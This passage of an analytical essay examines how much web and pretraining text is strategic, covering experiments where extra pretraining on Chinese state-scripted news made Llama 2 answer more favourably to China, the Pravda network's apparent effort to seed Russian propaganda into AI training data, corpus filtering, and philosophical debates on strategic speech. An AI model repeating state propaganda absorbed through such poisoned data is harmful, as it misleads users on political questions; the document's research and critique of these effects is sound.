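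### Training a model on more state text

A 1.64 percent share might be too small to affect a model, or it might matter a great deal on subjects where the share is higher. To test whether such text can change a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave extra pretraining to Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had been trained on little Chinese text.

The researchers trained separate copies of a model on three kinds of Chinese text, which were scripted news, other news from state-controlled papers on similar topics, and general web documents from CulturaX that had little overlap with state text. They trained each copy on up to 64,000 examples, then briefly on the same mostly English instructions so that it could answer questions. They then asked each copy, in Chinese, 144 questions about China and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to China than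 the answer from a copy without the extra pretraining.

After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the new answers won almost 80 percent of the comparisons. They would have won about half if the extra text had made no difference. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so together they contained no more than about 3.3 million tokens.

General Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable. Other state-controlled news had a larger effect, and scripted news had the largest. Part of the 80 percent therefore comes from training on more Chinese text, and only the remainder can come from what the state wrote. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the copy trained on general web text answered that it is, while the copy trained on scripted news answered that it is not and called China a democratic country.

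The direction of the effect is fairly well established, because Waight and colleagues found it again with Llama 3.1. Its size in a commercial model is much less certain. In the experiment, state text was the only extra training text and came last, when new material has the most influence, whereas in ordinary pretraining it would be a small part of the mixture. The effect was also weaker when the researchers gave the instructions in Chinese.

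Companies rarely publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect signs that it contained state text. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave commercial models the first half of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. Messing, one of the researchers, has since reported substantially higher rates for newer models. These results are good evidence that the models were trained on such phrases, but they don't show how often the phrases appeared in the training data.

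### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to put propaganda into AI systems is the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat. Its sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, presented as independent news. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network had about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read the sites, so several research groups think the main target is AI, a tactic they call "LLM grooming". At least one developer has removed the network's domains from its training data, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes.

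Much less of this output has reached Common Crawl, at least in English. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found 37 articles from the network's English site in the archive as of November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. A single monthly crawl holds about two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 had been in one crawl, they would have made up 0.002 percent of it.

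DFRLab expects this material to skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That is possible, because its share could be far higher among pages about a particular village or battle, as it was for Chinese documents about party plenums. But DFRLab didn't measure the share by subject.

Brandizzi, a researcher who has worked on training data, reported a much larger count in *The Digital Poisoners*. He searched 29.1 billion non-English Common Crawl documents for 306 domains that he associated with the network, and found almost two million documents from 2024 alone. When he compared the documents he found from all years with typical propaganda phrases, only about 2.7 percent qualified as hardcore propaganda.

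His domain list is probably too broad. The matches begin in 2013, and about two thirds of them are in Ukrainian or Slovak. "Pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages and appears in the names of established newspapers in Ukraine and Slovakia. If the list includes those newspapers, it counts Ukrainian reporting on the Russian invasion as Russian propaganda.

A page in Common Crawl may not end up in a model's training data, because developers filter the archive first. DFRLab tried to find out whether propaganda was in the training data of an open model, Llama 3.1 405B, by giving it the opening of an article and seeing whether it could continue the text. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so the lab used older propaganda.

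The model reproduced an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had captured that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model could not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian operation called Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab takes this as a sign that the pages never entered the training data. This is weak evidence, because models memorise only a small part of their training data and are more likely to memorise text that appears in it many times.

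The lab also looked at Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media through their own websites. Common Crawl had captured many pages from these sites, but every page the lab checked was empty, because scripts add the articles in the browser. An audit that counted captured addresses would have wrongly counted thousands of empty pages as propaganda. Press releases on the same sites loaded as ordinary text, and the model could reproduce parts of some of them.

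The most widely quoted figure about the Pravda network comes from a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which asked ten leading chatbots about false claims the network had spread. According to Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*, the chatbots repeated the claims 33.55 percent of the time, debunked them 48.22 percent of the time and otherwise gave no real answer.

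Many chatbots search the web before they answer and can repeat an article published that morning, so a chatbot could repeat a third of the claims without having trained on any Pravda pages. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard's own description of the network as infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve. Even so, the NewsGuard result is often taken as evidence about training data. Alliance for Securing Democracy, for example, cites it after saying that the network's articles have entered the training data of major chatbots.

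Some of the network's claims may also reach training data through other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network's domains in Wikipedia articles and in X's Community Notes. If a Wikipedia editor summarises a Pravda article, its claims enter the corpus under Wikipedia's address, so they can't be identified using a list of propaganda sites.

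### State media, propaganda and manipulation

Much of what state media publishes, such as the article about Davido's album, is not propaganda. A lot of propaganda also comes from other sources, including political parties and volunteers who repeat a government's arguments on their own blogs. The 0.19 percent of English pages is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the amount of propaganda.

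Text matching comes closer to measuring propaganda, because Waight and colleagues started from articles that the authorities had scripted or selected. They say that academics would broadly call this material propaganda, but they avoid the word because people also use it to discredit media they oppose. A match doesn't show why someone published a page. If a critic of the Chinese government quotes 150 words of an official speech to criticize it, that page could be counted along with one from a newspaper that printed the speech on instructions.

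Propaganda isn't always manipulative either. Li and colleagues found that Russian state outlets said Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian ones said Russia annexed it. Each government wants readers to accept its view of the territory and chooses its words accordingly. Even if only one description is accurate, a reader who knows which government runs the outlet can at least allow for its interest.

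The Pravda network hides the source of reports it republishes. If it copies a report from the Russian state agency TASS onto a site that looks like local news, the words stay the same, but readers no longer know they came from TASS. Text matching would treat the two copies alike. A list of outlets could distinguish them only if someone had already identified the new site, and the network keeps adding domains.

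## How filtering changes the mix

Two common quality filters cut promotional text from 18.8 percent of a web corpus, one to 8.6 percent and the other to 5.1 percent. One of the filters also raised the combined share of blogs, comment sections and nonfiction writing from 38 to 49 percent. A filtered corpus can therefore contain much less advertising and a larger share of argument, although developers use these filters mainly to improve models' scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

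Developers usually filter web text by blocking some domains, applying simple rules to the remaining text, removing duplicates, and using a trained classifier to choose among the pages that are left.

### Blocked domains and simple rules

A blocklist removes every page from the sites it lists. *TildeOpen LLM* describes how the Latvian company Tilde prepared training data for a model covering 34 European languages. Tilde examined the 300 most frequent domains in each language and blocked those with unsafe content or poor machine translation. It also dropped sources with more than four subdomains (such as shop.example.com), because these typically contain spam. Such lists can remove known spam networks, but they leave most ordinary shops.

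The next filters are based on the text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied several standard ones to a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl.

| Filter | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| English only | 28.2% |
| Repetition rule | 45.3% |
| Common-word rule | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb: all three plus similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline: RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a quality score | 2.1% |

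The repetition rule drops documents that repeat too many lines, paragraphs or word sequences. The common-word rule requires at least two occurrences of words such as "the", "of" and "with". If the first three filters worked independently, they would leave 0.282 × 0.453 × 0.504, or 6.4 percent of the tokens. RefinedWeb leaves 13 percent even though it has more rules, so many pages must fail several rules. Much of the loss is text in languages other than English. The remaining rules keep a little under half of the English text.

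These rules catch crude spam. A page that repeats "cheap flights Lisbon" forty times fails both the repetition rule and the common-word rule. Tilde also dropped documents if they had fewer than 50 words, if capitals made up more than 23 percent of their characters, or if their words were much longer than average. The word-length rule would catch the run-together keywords that spammers used in 2004.

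Some product pages fail too. Tilde limits digits to 11 percent of characters, and the listing "Oak table 120 x 80 x 75 cm £400 SKU 48213" is about 37 percent digits. But a tide table, one of the clearest examples of text that isn't strategic, would fail the same test. The water-filter company's blog post would probably pass every rule because it is 600 words of normal prose.

The rules can also remove text that developers want. Idahl and colleagues cite a finding about Nemotron-CC, a large English corpus built from Common Crawl, that standard rules removed 18 percent of the high-quality tokens.

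It is unclear how much the filtering rules change the promotional share, because the main WebOrganizer and HPLT counts cover text that had already been filtered. Myntti and colleagues worried that cleaning might remove more of some registers than of others, so they used a less thoroughly cleaned version of HPLT v2 for their experiments.

### Repeated pages and repeated lines

Removing duplicate pages seems to have raised the share of sales text in HPLT 3.0, probably in part because it removed copies of encyclopedia articles. Removing duplicate lines can instead take the advertising out of a page and leave the rest.

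Tilde removed repeated lines at the beginnings and ends of documents, including advertisements and links to other articles. For most languages, it then counted a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences had appeared before, and a document as a duplicate if more than half of its paragraphs were duplicates.

Suppose a shop uses the same three paragraphs about delivery, returns and guarantees on every product page. If the product description is one paragraph, three of the page's four paragraphs are duplicates, and the filter removes the whole page. If the description is five paragraphs, three of eight are duplicates, and the filter keeps the page. The filter therefore keeps more pages from shops that write long descriptions.

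Line removal also changes the pages that survive filtering. If the water-filter company ended every post with the same discount offer, the software could delete the offer and keep the explanation of lead pipes. An annotator would then see a more informative page than the company published, though the company's purpose was the same. Counts made after this step may therefore understate promotion on pages that combine it with information.

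### Learned quality scores

The last step ranks the remaining pages. Wettig and colleagues studied two classifiers that developers use for this. The FineWeb-Edu classifier is a small language model trained to reproduce a larger model's ratings of how educational a page is. DCLM-fasttext uses words and pairs of adjacent words to score how closely a page resembles a reference collection of mostly GPT-4 conversations.

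Neither classifier measures advertising directly. A product page tends to score badly because it teaches little, or because a list of sizes and prices doesn't read like a chatbot's answer.

Ostendorff stresses that "quality" here means a page's predicted usefulness for training, which is only a proxy for the resulting model's benchmark performance. Classifiers also disagree about quality. Ostendorff compared the scores that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM gave websites with the share of each site's pages that passed GneissWeb, a filter from IBM. The correlation was 0.29 for FineWeb-Edu and −0.06 for DCLM. Some of this disagreement comes from language, because DCLM gives non-English sites much higher scores, but two filters can select different text even when both are meant to select for quality.

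Roughly half of the variation in scores is between sites, so a strict cut-off will often remove nearly all of a shop's pages. Ostendorff suggests selecting pages during the crawl, by fetching about three from each site, scoring them, and returning for more where the scores were high. In simulations, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as crawling every site to the same depth. Ostendorff warns that it could reduce the share of languages, regions and kinds of text that the classifiers score poorly. It would also make later counts harder to interpret, because many low-scoring pages would never enter the archive.

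### The mix before and after two filters

Wettig and colleagues ranked the pages in their 200-billion-token corpus with each classifier and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had about 30 billion tokens. The table gives the percentage of tokens in each category before and after filtering. Politics and Religion are topics, so they overlap with the formats above them.

| Category | Before | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
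|---|---|---|---|
| Product Page | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| News (Org.) | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Spam / Ads | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| About (Org.) | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| **Four promotional formats** | **18.8** | **8.6** | **5.1** |
| Personal Blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment Section | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Nonfiction Writing | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| **Blogs, comments and nonfiction** | **37.8** | **34.3** | **49.4** |
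| Politics | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Religion | 4.8 | 8.1 | 5.7 |

A filter can't add text, so a category's share grows only when the filter removes a larger fraction of the other text. Each filter kept about 15 percent of all tokens. FineWeb-Edu kept about 5 percent of the product-page tokens, and DCLM kept about 4 percent. For political text, FineWeb-Edu kept 16 percent and DCLM kept 24 percent.

The two filters also removed different kinds of promotion. FineWeb-Edu cut the share of Spam / Ads by about three quarters but left much of the organisational news, while DCLM cut the organisational news and left much of the Spam / Ads. This may be partly because a fluent but pointless article can resemble a chatbot's answer, which DCLM's filter selects for, without having the educational value that FineWeb-Edu's filter selects for.

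The change in political text affects any count that includes open argument. Adding all political and religious text to the four promotional formats gives a deliberately generous total of 31.5 percent before filtering. The total falls to 25.2 percent with FineWeb-Edu and 23.2 percent with DCLM, a much smaller drop than for promotion alone. The amount of political and religious text was about two thirds that of promotional text before filtering, but about twice as much after filtering with FineWeb-Edu and three and a half times as much with DCLM.

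A narrower estimate counts only political and religious text in blogs, comments and nonfiction. Before filtering, that was about 4.8 percent of tokens, assuming that topic and format are unrelated. On the same assumption, the shares after filtering are:

FineWeb-Edu = 0.166 × 0.343 = 5.7 percent

DCLM-fasttext = 0.181 × 0.494 = 8.9 percent

By this estimate, promotional formats and argument together fall from 23.6 percent to about 14 percent under either filter, but argument makes up more of what is left. The estimate is rough because topic and format may be more closely related after filtering.

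Argument probably survives filtering because it often looks like explanation. An essay in favour of a higher inheritance tax has full sentences, defined terms and reasons, much like a good answer to a question about tax. The classifiers score the text without any information about the writer's purpose, so skilful advocacy could score higher than an accurate list of drill bits.

FineWeb-Edu also removes some promotion by filtering out much of the text on subjects where it is common. Entertainment falls from 8.1 to 1.6 percent of tokens, Finance & Business from 7.5 to 3.7, and Travel from 3.3 to 1.3. This may also remove text that isn't promotional, such as personal travel diaries.

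### Selection within each category

The table shows how many tokens of each format the filters kept, but not which pages. To measure how much the choice of pages matters, Wettig and colleagues built corpora with the same proportions of topics and formats as the filtered ones, but chose the pages within each category at random, and trained a model on each corpus. The models trained on randomly chosen pages achieved 84 percent of FineWeb-Edu's average improvement on nine benchmarks, but only 35 percent of DCLM's.

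DCLM's benefit depends heavily on which blogs and comments it keeps. The blogs it keeps might be calmer or more argumentative than average, and format labels don't show which. To find out, someone would have to label samples of pages from before and after filtering for persuasion.

The fall from 18.8 percent also reflects only the last step. Rules and deduplication had already shrunk the corpus, so the final 30 billion tokens are less than 2 percent of the original text. Publishers' opt-outs had changed the mix before any filtering began.

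### Marketing in the top quality tier

Some marketing gets through even the stricter filters. Nemotron-CC combines several classifiers to sort its documents into five quality tiers. Idahl and colleagues took 10,000 documents from each tier and rated them with propella-1, which scores commercial bias separately from other properties. Documents in the higher tiers were better written and more informative on average, but the "high" tier still included some with heavy commercial bias, some that were pure marketing, and some that were incomplete or had little information.

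A single quality score can let promotional text through a filter because a page's strengths can make up for its weaknesses. A mattress company's guide to back pain might be clear, accurate and well organised, but recommend the company's own mattress in every section. A classifier that rates educational value could reasonably give it a high score. Separate ratings for educational value and commercial content would let a developer keep educational pages but drop the heavily commercial ones.

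The audit shows that the top tier contains marketing, but not that marketing is common there. Even if only 1 percent of the documents were heavily commercial, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 of them. Idahl and colleagues checked propella-1's ratings only against another model's, not against people's. They had not yet tested whether removing heavily commercial documents produces a better model, and they call that test the most important next step.

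### Removing subjects to remove propaganda

Tilde, unusually, tried to filter out propaganda. For all languages, it blocked domains sanctioned by the European Union or restricted by Latvia's media regulator. *TildeOpen LLM* describes this step as a legal obligation. When Tilde examined the remaining Russian text, it still found material hostile to Ukraine and the West.

Tilde then applied a further filter to the Russian documents only. A topic model, which groups documents by the words that tend to occur together, sorted them into 200 clusters. Tilde deleted the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

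Tilde argues in its defence that Russian law restricts what people can publish on these subjects. Since March 2022, public opposition to the war in Ukraine can bring a prison sentence of up to 15 years, and Russia has also widened its restrictions on speech about LGBT people. Russian web pages on these subjects are therefore likely to repeat the state's view, whatever their writers think. Text in the other languages comes from countries where people can disagree in public, so the model can still learn about the war from Ukrainian, Polish or German pages.

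One objection is that the filter removes subjects rather than propaganda. A cluster about war could contain a ministry's justification of the invasion, but also a grandmother's memoir of the siege of Leningrad and reporting by Russian journalists in exile. A cluster about LGBT subjects could contain a teenager's request for advice. Propaganda about gas prices or vaccines could remain in a cluster about energy or health. *TildeOpen LLM* acknowledges that the filtering may lose social and cultural nuance, for example from forums.

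The legal argument is also strongest for pages about the invasion published in Russia after March 2022. But Tilde drew on large existing corpora, including HPLT v2, whose crawls date mostly from 2012 to 2022, so many of the deleted pages could be older than the law. History is a particularly broad category to remove on these grounds.

The 5 percent figure doesn't show how well the filter worked. State media supplied about 1 percent of Russian pages in FineWeb-2, so the topic filter probably removed several times as much text as a list of those outlets would have. It may have caught a lot of state messaging on other sites, which the Chinese evidence suggests can be common, or most of the deleted pages may have been harmless. Reading a few hundred deleted documents and a few hundred surviving ones would have given a rough idea of how often the filter deleted harmless pages and how often it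 missed state messaging.

Tilde reports no such sample, and it didn't train a second model without the topic filter because of the cost. It also didn't test systematically for political bias, partly because suitable tests don't exist for most of the model's languages. The filter may well have reduced pro-Kremlin answers in Russian, but no one has measured that, or what the model failed to learn about Russian history.

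### Models trained on a single register

Training a separate model on each kind of text makes its effect easier to see. Myntti and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on up to 100 billion tokens from a single register, or kind of text. They trained others on mixtures of registers and on a random sample of the whole corpus. The table shows some of the models' average scores on nine multiple-choice benchmarks, which cover subjects such as school science, everyday physics and social situations. "Core mix" means equal parts of how-to instructions, descriptions, and texts that combine instruction with information.

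| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Core mix plus Opinion | 47.5% |
| Core mix | 46.6% |
| Random sample of all registers | 45.7% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| How-to Instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 44.1% |
| News | 41.8% |
| Informational Persuasion | 39.3% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

The model trained on Informational Persuasion, which is mostly advertisements and commercial sites, did badly on every benchmark and scored worse than random guessing on a set of difficult science questions. Between 2 billion and 100 billion tokens of training, its average score rose by less than 6 points, while the Opinion model's rose by more than 10.

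Opinion text, which includes reviews, opinion blogs and sermons, was surprisingly useful. The model trained on it did especially well on questions about social situations and common sense. Adding opinion text to the core mix raised the average score by almost a point, even though it reduced each of the other components from a third of the text to a quarter. Myntti and colleagues trained only one model on each dataset, so a difference that small could be partly chance. The gap of more than 5 points between Opinion and Informational Persuasion is much harder to explain by chance.

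These results don't show that persuasive purpose makes text bad for training. News articles also scored poorly, and much of the Opinion register is meant to change readers' minds. Sales pages probably do badly for simpler reasons, such as repetitive wording and a narrow range of subjects. Myntti and colleagues never added Informational Persuasion to any of their mixtures, so the experiment also doesn't show whether a little sales text harms a varied corpus.

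The results suggest that developers who choose data by benchmark scores will tend to remove sales pages and keep opinion, much as DCLM does.

### Mixtures tuned to benchmarks

Wettig and colleagues used benchmark performance to set the proportions directly. They trained 512 very small models on different random mixtures, used the results to predict how any mixture would perform, and searched for the best one. For two benchmarks combined, the best predicted mix had 5.3 percent product pages, 0.6 percent organisational news, 0.9 percent organisations' "about" pages and practically no Spam / Ads, which reduced the total share of promotion from 18.8 to 6.8 percent.

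A larger model trained on this mix of formats averaged 53.4 percent on nine benchmarks, compared with 51.6 percent for one trained on the original proportions. This is close to an experiment on removing commercial text, but tutorials also rose from 3.6 to 20.3 percent of the tokens and academic writing from 2.7 to 16.9 percent. Either change could account for the improvement.

The search favoured mixtures close to the original corpus, which would have kept some product pages in, so the remaining pages aren't strong evidence that a model needs some advertising. The best mix also depended on the benchmark. Promotional formats made up 12.4 percent of the mix when Wettig and colleagues tuned only for HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, and 9.2 percent when they tuned only for MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge.

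### Training without filters

Developers may not always filter this heavily. Mohri and colleagues trained models of different sizes on their sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, repeating the text many times. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with the unfiltered sample.

Adding documents with their words in random order slowed the smaller models down but eventually helped a larger one, perhaps because words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together. Keyword-stuffed pages share some of these properties, so search spam might harm large models less than developers usually assume.

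The result depends on having far more computing power than data. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training without filters on a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl could become the best choice at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which is well beyond current training runs. If developers reached that point and dropped their filters, the sales pages and spam would return to the training data.

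Mohri and colleagues measured how well the models predicted other text, mostly clean or educational web pages and synthetic articles. They note that false text could still do harm if it looks exactly like good text, but report that they did not find a large amount of such text in Common Crawl. Their tests probably would not detect fake reviews, however, because a model can learn grammar and facts about headphones as well from a fake review as from a real one.

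### What the benchmarks leave unmeasured

Most of these experiments evaluate training text by how well a model trained on it answers multiple-choice questions or predicts other text. Myntti and colleagues point out that this puts song lyrics at a disadvantage, because none of their benchmarks tests poetry. Sales pages are at the same disadvantage, because none of the benchmarks tests whether a model can write an advertisement, recognise one, or compare two competing products fairly.

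The benchmarks also don't measure some behaviour that might get worse when the training data contains more persuasive text. A model could score well on science questions and still recommend a purchase when the honest advice is to buy nothing. It could also present one side of a dispute about taxes as settled, or fail to warn a user that a discount deadline is fake. Removing advertisements might reduce the unneeded recommendations but make the model worse at spotting fake deadlines, since it may be slower to recognise sales tricks it has rarely seen.

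*Deep Ignorance* (2025) shows how researchers could test this, although it concerns hazardous biology. It compares a model trained on unfiltered data with models trained on data filtered to remove that subject. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the amount of training couldn't explain a difference between them. The stricter filter removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training stage.

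A similar test for commercial text would train one model without the heavily commercial pages and another without an equal number of random pages on the same subjects. Researchers would ask both models for buying advice, summaries of disputed questions, and help with messages that contain a sales trick. Idahl and colleagues have published commercial bias ratings for about 156 million documents in Nemotron-CC's high-quality split, so a team could begin without having to label the corpus.

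## What the counts can show about the claim

Someone who uses the counts to argue that human text is already strategic needs three premises:

1. The labels pick out text that its writers meant mainly for strategic purposes.
2. The labelled text is a fair sample of human text.
3. The share of text with those labels is large, which means more than half for the majority version of the claim, or above a stated threshold for the large-share version.

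If all three are true, then most human text, or a large share of it, is strategic. This wouldn't show that language is strategic by nature, or that honest discourse is a hopeless ideal. Habermas, Foucault and Bourdieu disagreed mainly about these stronger conclusions rather than about how much text is strategic.

### From labels to purposes

The labels in the existing counts are only indirect evidence of a page's purpose, and they can err in both directions. Let *s* be the share of text with promotional labels, *a* the strategic fraction of that text, and *b* the strategic fraction of everything else:

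strategic share = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

In the WebOrganizer count, *s* is 18.8 percent of tokens. Even if all of that text is strategic, the total reaches half only if *b* is at least 38 percent. If *a* is 85 percent, *b* has to be about 42 percent. The majority version of the claim therefore depends on how many blogs, news stories, forum answers and tutorials have a strategic aim that the labels miss, and assuming a high *b* without evidence means assuming most of the conclusion.

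The large-share version of the claim needs much less. If *a* were 85 percent and *b* were 10 percent, the strategic share would be 24 percent, which passes a threshold of one fifth but not one third.

Researchers could estimate *b* by sampling a few hundred pages without promotional labels, finding out who paid for them, and asking the writers what they hoped to achieve. A travel blogger might admit that a hotel provided a free stay, which readers could not have learned from the page. But some writers would lie, others would deceive themselves about their motives, and the people behind spam sites would probably not reply.

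### What the public web leaves out

A web crawl contains almost no private conversation, few personal letters, and very little of the email and chat people write. Most meetings, lessons and phone calls are never written down, so they matter only if the claim is about language in general, not just writing.

Private messages usually go to someone who knows the writer and can quickly object, so they are more like the friend's warning about snow in Chicago than a product page. Public pages mostly address strangers, and a company has reason to pay for a website if those strangers might become customers. A shop can add thousands of pages to the web from one template, but private conversations, such as a couple deciding who will collect the children from school, add none.

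Strategic writing therefore probably makes up a larger share of web text than of all writing. This isn't certain, because people also flatter, haggle and make excuses in private. For example, a student may write affectionately to their parents before asking them for money.

The amount of private writing missing from the counts also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that people write 100 private words for every word they publish, and that 10 percent of the private words and 60 percent of the public ones are strategic. The overall share is then 10.5 percent. If every public word were strategic, the share would still be only 10.9 percent. Under these assumptions, even a perfect count of the web would be almost no help in estimating the share for human writing as a whole.

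A critic can avoid this problem by limiting the claim to web text or to pretraining corpora. The couple's messages are not in the corpus, so the sample can leave them out if the question is what a model learns from. But the narrower claim doesn't support conclusions about how people generally use language.

### Persuasion as a share of the economy

Economists have tried to measure persuasion in a setting that the web mostly misses, which is people's work. In "One Quarter of GDP Is Persuasion" (1995), Deirdre McCloskey and Arjo Klamer took a government table of American occupations and guessed what fraction of each job consists of persuading people. They then added up the results:

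persuasion share = sum of (weight × workers in the occupation) ÷ all workers

Antioch (2013), in *Revisiting McCloskey and Klamer after a quarter of a century*, reproduces McCloskey and Klamer's figures for how much work in 1993 was persuasion. McCloskey and Klamer gave lawyers, public relations specialists and religious workers a weight of 1; managers, salespeople and teachers 0.75; police and authors 0.5; and natural scientists 0.25. Occupations left off their list counted as zero. With these weights, persuasion came to the equivalent of 31.3 million workers out of 119.3 million, or 26.3 percent.

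Nine groups with a weight of 0.75 account for 26.0 million of those 31.3 million. They are managers, salespeople, teachers, counsellors, editors and reporters, and four kinds of supervisor. The table shows how the 1993 total changes if only the weight of these groups changes.

| Weight for the nine groups | Persuasion as a share of all work |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.7% |
| 0.50 | 19.0% |
| 0.75 | 26.3% |
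| 1.00 | 33.5% |

McCloskey calls the weights guesses, and she has changed some of them. For *How to Buy, Sell, Make, Manage, Produce, Transact, Consume with Words* (McCloskey, 2007), she used employment figures from 2005 and lowered the weight for educators from 0.75 to 0.5 and for police and health workers from 0.5 to 0.25. The result was about 25 percent. With the older weights for those groups, it would have been 28.4 percent.

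Antioch kept the original weights and found that the share had risen to 29.1 percent by 2003 and 30.0 percent by 2009. About half of the rise between 1993 and 2003 comes from one change in the job categories. The 1993 list has 100,000 actors and directors, while the 2003 list has 2.1 million people in a group that also includes artists, musicians and producers, all with a weight of 1. Antioch acknowledges that the categories changed and considers 2003 and 2009 the better comparison, and between those years the share rose by less than one percentage point.

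These are shares of employment, and turning them into shares of GDP takes more guesses. Antioch starts with labour's share of American national income, about 60 percent. If 30 percent of that comes from persuasion, persuasion in labour accounts for 18 percent of national income. Assuming that a fifth to a quarter of capital income also comes from persuasion adds 8 to 10 points, for a total of 26 to 28 percent. Antioch suggests that the true figure may be closer to 30 percent, because national accounts may not fully reflect the value of brands. McCloskey, in *Hayekian Liberalism Expressed in Speech Made Us Rich and Free* (2019), reports about 17 percent when she assigns weights to industries' output instead of to jobs.

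None of these calculations has anything like the hand-labelled sample that researchers can use to check a text classifier. McCloskey suggests getting one by interviewing workers in depth or riding along in police cars and listening. The officers she has talked to estimate that persuasion makes up more than a quarter of their work.

Even a precise figure wouldn't show that a quarter of communication is strategic, because much of the persuasion McCloskey counts is honest. She distinguishes persuasion from orders, information and coercion, but her total includes both a nurse who convinces a patient to keep taking blood-pressure medicine and a salesperson who lies about a car. McCloskey contrasts "real conversation" with what Habermas calls strategic speech, but her occupational weights don't separate the two.

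The figures also measure working time, very little of which goes into published text. Authors, technical writers, editors and reporters accounted for only 0.3 million of the 31.3 million persuasion workers in 1993. McCloskey puts advertising at less than 2 percent of GDP. Most of the persuasion she has in mind takes place in offices, classrooms and shops, where web crawlers can't record it.

### Whether strategic speech depends on communicative speech

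A count can't prove or refute Habermas's reply that strategic speech depends on communicative speech, whether 10 percent of the text is strategic or 90 percent. The reply has to be judged by his argument about language.

That argument uses terms from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A seller might write a fake review that says "These headphones still work after three years." Reporting something is an illocutionary act, meaning something a speaker does in speaking, and a sale that results from the report is a perlocutionary effect. An honest reviewer can report that the headphones work without selling any, but the fake review sells headphones only if readers take it as a report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas concludes that language aimed at understanding is the "original mode" and that its strategic use is "parasitic" on it.

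Habermas also argues, in *Communication and the Evolution of Society*, that speakers can't opt out of certain assumptions that understanding requires. Anyone who performs, understands or answers a speech act has already made them. On this view, the fake reviewer has claimed to be truthful, so a reader who discovers the fraud can accuse the seller of lying.

Critics also object that Habermas conflates understanding with agreement. A shopper has to know what "still work after three years" means, and perhaps believe it, but that is much less than agreeing with the seller on reasons for what each should do. Strategic speech clearly depends on people understanding words, but Uwe Steinhoff could accept that and still hold that communication is one more means to an end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear whether Habermas thinks the normal use of language includes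 agreement on shared norms.

The argument also fits hidden strategies better than open ones. "Pay by Friday or we will cut off your electricity" works if the customer understands the sentence and believes the threat, even if they don't think the company is seeking agreement. A discount offer works in much the same way, and most product pages are openly meant to sell. Even if fake reviews are parasitic on honest ones, ordinary advertising may not be.

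Antioch describes an economic model by Paul Milgrom that makes this objection more precise. Sellers in the model disclose only the facts that suit them, and buyers can verify those facts. If a seller leaves out an important fact, sophisticated buyers infer that the seller is trying to dupe them, so they buy less. These buyers can therefore learn from a seller without assuming that the seller wants to reach an understanding with them.

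A defender of Habermas could reply that the model assumes a shared language, since "two-year guarantee" must already mean the same thing to both sides. McCloskey's complaint about theories of bargaining supports this reply. She points out that purely self-interested players in an endlessly repeated game can reach almost any outcome, so the theory predicts very little unless the players already share some social agreements.

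### Power that doesn't depend on the writer's aim

Followers of Foucault can dismiss the counts for a different reason: text written only to inform can still affect how people are treated and how they see themselves. For example, an encyclopedia article from 1960 might list homosexuality as a mental disorder, as American psychiatrists then did. Suppose its author consulted the leading textbooks, described them accurately and had nothing to sell. Coders using any of the codebooks would label the article as information, and it is communicative by the definition used here. Yet it could help a doctor justify a treatment or an employer justify a dismissal, or lead a reader to conclude that they are ill.

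Foucault draws attention to this kind of power in the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), where he asks who speaks about sex, from what position, and which institutions "store and distribute the things that are said". He says his main aim is not to determine whether such talk leads people to truth or falsehood. An encyclopedia is one such institution, and its categories can affect people's lives whatever its writers intended.

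Foucault also denied that power is a possession like wealth. In a lecture passage quoted in Hendricks (2014), *Michel Foucault*, he describes individuals as "relays" through whom power passes, who both submit to it and exercise it. The encyclopedia author can be a relay without having any strategy. On this view, if a count of writers' aims classed 5 percent of web text as persuasive, promotional or manipulative, it would not show that power is absent from the other 95 percent.

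Bourdieu would add that part of the article's authority comes from outside its words, from the respected encyclopedia it appears in and the professors of medicine it cites. The same paragraph in a handwritten leaflet would convince fewer people, though its reasons would be no worse. A classifier that reads only the extracted text gives both versions the same label.

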